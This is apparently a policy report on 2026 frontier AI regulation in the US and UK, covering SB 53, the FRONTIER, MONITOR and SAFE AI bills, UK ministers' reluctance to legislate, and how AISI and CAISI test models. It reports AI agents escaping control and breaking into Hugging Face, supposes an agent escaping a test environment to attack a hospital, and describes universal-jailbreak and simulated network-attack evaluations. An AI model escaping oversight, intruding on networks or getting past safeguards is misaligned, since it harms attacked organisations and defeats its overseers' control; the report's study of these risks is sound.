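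California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI risk, defines incidents so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is the best-known case of AI agents escaping control, and the law was already in force. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and public accounts mention neither. Without such harm, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

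### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the "Byrd rule" senators can strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how a Senate committee tried to avoid this by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted money from a broadband programme. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

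In December Trump tried again with the executive order in which he attacked Biden's AI policy. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. He also asked two federal agencies to consider national rules that would override state ones and told his advisers to draft legislation.

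A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can override one. EPIC, a privacy group, has used this argument against every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but SB 53 stayed in force and New York kept its law's start date. The order's main effect on frontier rules has probably been to move the dispute to Congress.

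In Congress, the sponsors of one bill gradually gave up on preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

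In July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, explained that it would displace new state laws only on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally keep control over how people use AI. Trahan's revised version, which she summarised in November, does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

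### Who could block a model?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The California Democratic senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October.

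| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what evidence | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Danger, judged with the help of independent verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Independent verifiers' assessment before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce secretary | Government tests showing unacceptable danger; a serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Stronger state laws survive |
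| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said it would revise |

The most important difference between the proposals is how they handle unclear evidence. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it, so unclear evidence would delay a release. Anthropic's draft would let a release go ahead unless the government proved its case. The other two leave more to officials' judgement.

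The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three congressional proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version had a 10^26 threshold and counted a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under that version. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would receive the reports and license the private organisations that check developers' work.

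*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission was serious because a regulator that relies on outside verifiers may hear of a problem only from someone inside the company.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use, which Trump's framework does not cover. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

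The draft would also let CAISI, the federal testing institute, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. They point out that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency powers would apply almost at once. If developers kept increasing training compute fourfold a year, the largest models would use eight times as much by then.

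The Next Web reported that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which put the figure of 50 people in its headline, reported the complaint that the draft let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". But SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both used that number to define catastrophic risk, and neither requires officials to wait for 50 casualties. The stronger objection is to the word "imminent", because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be dangerous for months before anyone could show that an attack was close. On the other hand, officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June on evidence they never published, and requiring them to persuade a court would prevent a repeat.

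Other members of Congress have narrower plans. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws.

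### Cost, innovation and the patchwork

Cost is a weak objection to the state laws because their heavier duties fall on only a few rich companies, most of which already had safety frameworks. The federal proposals could cost companies more, mainly through delay. A company that waits two months for approval while a rival launches could lose far more than it spends on the tests. Supporters can reply that every American competitor would face the same wait, but developers in China would not.

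Critics also worry about innovation. In a model statute, Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, argues that a patchwork of state rules "chills innovation" and particularly hurts start-ups and open-source developers. The revenue threshold addresses much of this concern for start-ups but less of it for open models, since a large company that publishes its weights has the same duties as one that sells access. Federal blocking powers would affect open models more, because a regulator that cannot suspend a model after release has good reason to be stricter beforehand.

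To fix the patchwork of state laws, Ball proposes that the federal government regulate how developers build and release models, and that states regulate how the models are used. This division is sensible because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California banned some kind of training, it would in effect set policy for people in the 49 other states, who cannot vote in California.

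So far, though, state laws don't differ much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in state and foreign rules. The main conflict Larch faced was between two deadlines, and it could satisfy both by meeting the earlier one. The objection that state laws form a patchwork may become stronger. When California's new legislative session opened in December, lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). New York has no obvious reason to adopt identical ones.

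Much of the dispute is therefore about what states would get in return for giving up their laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said the June draft did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), his group and others asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A strict federal law might satisfy some opponents of preemption, but the coalition wanted states to keep the right to go further even if one passed.

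### Can a federal law pass?

Public opinion favours regulation. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI and that 74% distrust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In October, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. However, "guardrails" could mean anything from published reports to licensing, and respondents give up nothing by supporting them.

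Attention rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The resignation probably made the subject more urgent, but it did not prompt the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. The coalition's letter to the Senate cited both whistleblowers and the summer's incidents with AI agents, so their effects are hard to separate.

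Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their own between the election and the new Congress (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, often on jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills expire and sponsors must reintroduce them.

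Democrats will still need Republican help, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Trump posted against AI regulation in September, and his administration continues to rely on voluntary arrangements. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

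Some Republicans are more open to binding rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", and Maloy is co-sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model may therefore be easier to pass than licensing or limits on the speed of development. It would also be the easiest for Trump to accept, since his administration has already claimed a similar power under export law.

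## What has the UK government done in 2026, and why is there still no frontier AI law?

By early December 2026 the British government had accepted that humans might lose control of AI, but it still refused to legislate for frontier developers. In 2023 ministers had said they understood the technology too poorly to write a law, whereas in 2026 they mostly said that Britain could not act alone. They spent money on cyber defence and testing, considered additions to a cyber security bill, and hoped for an agreement among the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

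### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the departments that dealt with AI, abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business department, and digital policy returned to the culture department, which had written the 2022 plan to leave AI to existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now works jointly for the business department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The move came with a promotion to Cabinet level, as World IP Review reported in *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

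Burnham had said that he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all, according to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026). A post at the centre of government suits a risk that crosses departments, but the reorganisation also caused confusion. In October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, had to write to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). In the same letter, she asked about a consultation on digital replicas of artists that the government had originally scheduled for the summer.

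In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether frontier AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether he was considering new statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Money for defence

Three days later, Narayan gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He announced no new duties for developers. The government had committed £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

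Narayan argued that known security measures and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. This supports the government's preference for guidance, since the precautions already existed. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AISI had all taken too few of them, which suggests that guidance alone is not enough even for experts. Narayan also reported that the organisations the agents had reached met their own countries' cyber security standards. The people running the agents were therefore the ones who lacked precautions, while most of the new money was for protecting potential victims.

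| Date in 2026 | Measure | Money | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Programmes on AI biosecurity and agent incidents | £115 million | Spending |
| 7 September | Cyber security in public services and the wider economy | £210 million, and £90 million over three years | Spending |
| 12 October | Wider use of frontier models to find flaws in government systems | – | Administrative |
| 12 October | Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | – | Under consideration |
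| 30 November | Testing of frontier AI, and cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils among others | £500 million from the Budget, on top of an earlier £200 million | Spending |
| 30 November | AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | – | Administrative |
| 30 November | "Manchester Compact" on AI | – | Proposal to other governments |

The sums may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice. The £500 million also covers so many things that it is hard to tell how much more testing of frontier models the government will pay for.

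The October package, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), built on two pilots in which officials used frontier models to defend government systems. The pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also began working out how the government should respond to a major incident with AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies the government normally plans for.

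Narayan launched the package with a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), in which he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the press release, he asked developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. This request was not legally binding, and sixteen companies had promised much the same in Seoul two years earlier.

He compared AISI's role to that of the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded, rightly, that institutions matter as well as laws. But the comparison doesn't help his case much. An Act of Parliament gave the inspectors their powers, including the power to enter a factory without the owner's consent, while AISI has the experts but no such power.

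### Could the cyber bill do the job?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a frontier AI law in the government's programme. It would set tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines.

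If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and disabled a hospital's appointment system, the bill would require the hospital to report the attack the next day. It would not require the developer to report the escape unless ministers added that duty. If the developer caught the agent before it reached the hospital, there would be no attack to report, though the government would probably want to know about the escape.

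Ministers seem to have noticed this problem. In October they promised to look at how organisations could report near misses, and at how to protect essential services from systems that evade human oversight. But they said they would "explore" changes to the bill and the rules around it, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The last phrase suggests they had hospitals and utilities in mind more than AI companies. Such operators can report what happens on their own networks, but they can't report what happens inside an AI developer's network because they can't see it.

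The bill did not clearly cover the government's own services. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in late November, ministers proposed an amendment promising a review of whether it should cover them.

### What Parliament asked for

Several groups of MPs and peers wanted much more. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the report called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI could get a remedy. Ministers missed the 14 November deadline to reply.

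On 15 September it emerged that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humans and perhaps escape their control. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The ban's sponsor, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also chairs the human rights committee. His two campaigns suggest that Parliament could regulate both present and future harms, although it would probably need different laws for each.

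The most detailed proposals came from the Commons business committee. In October it took evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their claims to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

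The committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not guarantee that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee wanted ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk the public should accept.

It identified ten gaps. The right-hand column below compares them with what ministers had said by 6 December.

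| Gap identified by the committee | Ministers' position |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Burnham's principles set no thresholds |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Opposed to compulsory testing before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Supported in principle, with help promised for British work on verification |
| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | Burnham wants human control "at every level", but has proposed no domestic rule |
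| No evidence of safety required before release | Opposed to compulsory independent testing |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Considering it under the cyber bill |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Developers should hold back models they cannot control |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | Narayan says openly distributed models make isolation impossible |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Not among Burnham's principles |
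| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Not among Burnham's principles |

Filling these gaps would give the state the power to obtain models, demand evidence before release, learn about incidents and stop a deployment. The power to stop a deployment would go further than the laws in California and New York and resemble the bills in Congress. The gap on irreversible releases mainly concerns open models.

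The committee did not think one law would be enough and suggested that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Combining them makes sense because each has an obvious gap. Criminal penalties, for instance, may deter a hacker but do nothing about an agent that breaks into a network without being told to. A general duty would cover that agent, but developers would probably object that it is vague, as they did in California.

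British governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. Burnham and his business secretary addressed much of the report before then.

### Burnham's four principles

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, and quoted a letter AISI had sent him the day before. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

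AISI was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. Burnham told the committee that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. He then proposed four principles, which Byrne, who was questioning him, published with the rest of the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026):

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
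- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- **AI for good.** Developers maximise the benefits and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The second and third principles closely match gaps in the committee's report, as Byrne noticed. But principles are not laws, as Khan pointed out, and Burnham offered these as the start of an international conversation without promising to make them law in Britain.

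His warning carried more weight because the attack on DWP, which pays benefits and pensions, had taken some services offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was continuing and the authorities did not know who was responsible. He also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

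Both pieces of evidence have limits. He gave no totals, and organisations may report more AI-assisted attacks partly because they have started looking for them. He also did not identify the model behind the DWP attack. If the attackers used an open model that anyone could already download, a new British licensing law would not have stopped them, though requiring developers to test models before publishing them might reduce such attacks in future.

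### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree the Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency from the US. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and discussed the risks with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

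Washington is the main obstacle to an international agreement. Trump has called talk of AI risk a hoax, and the White House reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global regulation, according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026). In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski argues that Britain can lead but needs both the US and China to take part. G20 leaders work by consensus, so a compact that both would sign may be as general as the Bletchley Declaration.

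Burnham has some room to negotiate. The White House has given American developers until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, so independent verification is probably the principle it would most easily accept. China signed the declarations at both Bletchley and Paris, although the US refused to sign in Paris. Even without enforcement, the compact could be useful if it led countries to accept one another's tests or gave developers a single form for reporting incidents.

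The wait until the summit is a bigger problem. In May, AISI published test results, which Narayan cited to Parliament, showing that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the tasks would be about five times as long by the summit (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3), and the newest models were already well ahead of the trend. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act, which is hard to reconcile with doing so little at home in the meantime.

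### The fear of losing access

On 6 December, the government gave its clearest reason for not legislating. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain might pass a law and then lose access to frontier models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said no country could pass such a law alone. But Narayan had said in September that testing was "good but clearly insufficient", and the head of MI6 had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

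Reynolds is right that most frontier developers are in the US and China, and the business committee agrees that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But he exaggerated when he compared a British law to rules with no players to regulate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a country can regulate what foreign companies sell there even if it cannot regulate how they make it. Britain does this with medicines and cars, and the EU does it with AI models. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

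It is harder to say whether companies would accept those terms. A developer would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, which is a larger market. But it would still lose all its British customers, while publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents would be a very small burden, particularly if it already does both under Californian law. A threat to leave is more credible against a law that could delay a release for months.

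Officials also have a narrower fear, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. They worry that a new regulator could lead American companies to stop giving AISI early access to their models. This is more plausible, because a company that stopped cooperating with AISI would lose some expert advice but no customers. Parliament could give companies a stronger reason to cooperate by making access a condition of selling the model in Britain. That would weaken the trust AISI now relies on, and British officials might see models later than they do today. It would also remove the current reason for keeping the arrangement voluntary, which is that companies can easily withdraw from it.

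AI developers may be less hostile to regulation than ministers fear. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had spoken directly to the leading companies and that some people in them thought intervention was needed. He was answering Byrne, who had pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies can sincerely want rules in general and still resist disclosing particular facts, and a legal duty to disclose would be most useful in those cases.

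Not passing a law does not guarantee access to American models either. British users lost Anthropic's two best models in June because of the American export controls, which no British law had provoked. Ministers are therefore right to worry about dependence on the US, but keeping American companies happy does not remove the risk of losing access.

### Does copyright law already ban frontier training?

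Narayan gave a different reason in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

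Lawyers disagreed with Narayan. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said he was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. Training on other people's work without permission can infringe their copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit. Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to license the huge amounts of text a frontier model needs.

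Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, but by the trial it had accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that claim. The case suggests that developers could easily avoid Narayan's ban by training their models in another country.

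Even if copyright did stop all frontier training in Britain, it would be the wrong tool for reducing systemic risk. It protects authors and artists, so a company that paid for all its data could legally train a model that helps people make weapons. It also doesn't require anyone to test a foreign model before British people use it. Until March 2026, the government's preferred policy was to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. If ministers had gone through with that, they would have removed the barrier Narayan later relied on. They are also trying to remove the other barrier by expanding Britain's computing infrastructure as part of their plan for growth.

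### Investment, upheaval and Washington

Fear of losing investment probably still matters, as it did under Starmer, but in late 2026 ministers cited it less in public than the fear of losing access. The business committee made an economic argument for regulation. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and it argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. If so, a law that increased trust could help growth. The estimates cover the benefits of AI, not the effects of regulation, so they cannot show whether a particular law would increase adoption enough to outweigh the delays it caused.

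Lobbying is another possible cause. Onwurah asked the government how Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, could keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, after taking what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She saw a clear conflict of interest. But no public evidence links Clifford's new job to the missing bill, which ministers had delayed before he took it. Ministers are also more reluctant to legislate than at least some of the companies seem to want.

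Public opinion does not seem to be stopping ministers from legislating. Campaigners for a law say polls consistently show support for regulating AI, and Narayan said in October that the public was right to expect the government to take the risks seriously. It is unclear, though, whether voters would still support regulation if it meant losing access to the best models.

Upheaval in government explains the lack of a bill in the summer better than it does in the autumn. The new prime minister, Burnham, had broken up the department that would have written the bill, and officials needed time to settle who was responsible for what. But within five months his ministers had found money, planned for incidents involving AI agents, set up a cabinet committee and drawn up a position for the G20. By December, Reynolds was saying that Britain should not have a law on compulsory testing, rather than that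 ministers needed more time to draft one.

That makes dependence on American companies and the government behind them the most convincing explanation for the policy in late 2026. It also fits Burnham's G20 plan. He has offered Britain as an "honest broker" between rival countries, and he may think he can do that better without first clashing with Washington over a British law. He could equally have argued that a country with its own rules would have something to offer in the negotiations, as the EU does. Ministers can still change course, since Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" stands and the cyber bill could include a duty on developers to report incidents. That duty would be the easiest part of the committee's report to adopt, because it would not delay any model releases.

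## What do the government testing institutes do, and what can they not do?

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and look for ways past their safeguards. Neither can demand a model from a developer or stop a release. They have found weaknesses that developers then worked to fix, and AISI's results are some of the best public evidence of how quickly models are getting better at hacking. There is much less evidence that their tests have affected whether or when a company released a model.

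### How an evaluation works

An evaluation before release starts with an agreement on access. The developer decides which version to share, for how long and on what terms. AISI gave up asking for models' weights in 2023, and its testers have since mostly worked through an interface, sending the model tasks much as a customer would. For some tests they use a version with its safeguards switched off, to find out what the model can do if somebody gets past them.

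The testers then choose which risks to examine. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, its first published tests, run in April 2024 on models already on sale, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The trade body techUK reports in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that the institute has since added effects on society, such as people's use of AI for political information and emotional support.

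Hacking is fairly easy to score. In a "capture the flag" task, the model must exploit a flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check whether it succeeded. In a harder test, called a "cyber range", the model must complete many steps in sequence in a simulated network, and testers record how often it reaches the end and how far it gets when it fails. Biology is more difficult to score because nobody can safely ask a model to help make a real pathogen, so testers rely on substitutes, such as laboratory problems that experts have already solved.

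The result also depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An attacker with more money than the testers could get the same model to do more than it did in the tests.

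Safeguards need separate tests because a model with dangerous abilities may still be fit to sell if users cannot reach them. Testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets the model to answer many kinds of request it should refuse. AISI measures how long its experts take to find one. Across several generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, but AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but probably not a state or a well-organised criminal group.

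The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can change the safeguards and submit them for another round of testing. The public learns less than the developer does, and learns it later. AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, after each model's release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Secrecy makes sense for flaws that a developer has not yet fixed, but it is harder to justify for a list of tested models, which would not help an attacker.

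### How AISI and CAISI compare

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since June 2025 |
| Money | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress to set it up in 2024 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Developers giving access | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 |
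| Main subjects | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, safeguards, crime | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, rival countries' models |

The two budget figures cover different years, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also says it has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI hired these staff while paying less than private companies do. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

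CAISI's advantage is its access to classified expertise from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. But under Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA rather than CAISI decides which models qualify for review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. That would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

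CAISI's best-known published evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent because the models' weights were public. The result suited the administration, which wanted other countries to buy American AI. That is a reason to check the methods, but the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

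### What AISI has found about hacking

AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after Anthropic announced the model and restricted access to it. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that takes a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

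The AI news site gentic.news later reported that Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on what appears to be the same range. The testers may have allowed more computing power or used a newer version, but chance could also explain the higher score. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. Small differences between models' scores on these ranges are therefore very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

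AISI tries to get round this by measuring a trend across many tasks and models. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks each model can reliably finish. If that length doubles every *d* months, a model that can handle tasks of length *L* today will have a successor that can handle, after *t* months,

*L* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI put *d* at 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7, according to gentic.news. The change matters more than it looks. With a doubling time of 8 months, one-hour tasks become 2.8-hour tasks after a year. At 4.7 months they become 5.9-hour tasks. The AI Security Institute discusses the question in a post titled *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

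A doubling time is estimated by fitting a line to a fairly small number of models, though, and one or two very good new ones can shift it, as seems to have happened here. It also doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble real networks. A long task with clear instructions may be easier for a model than a short one against an active defender.

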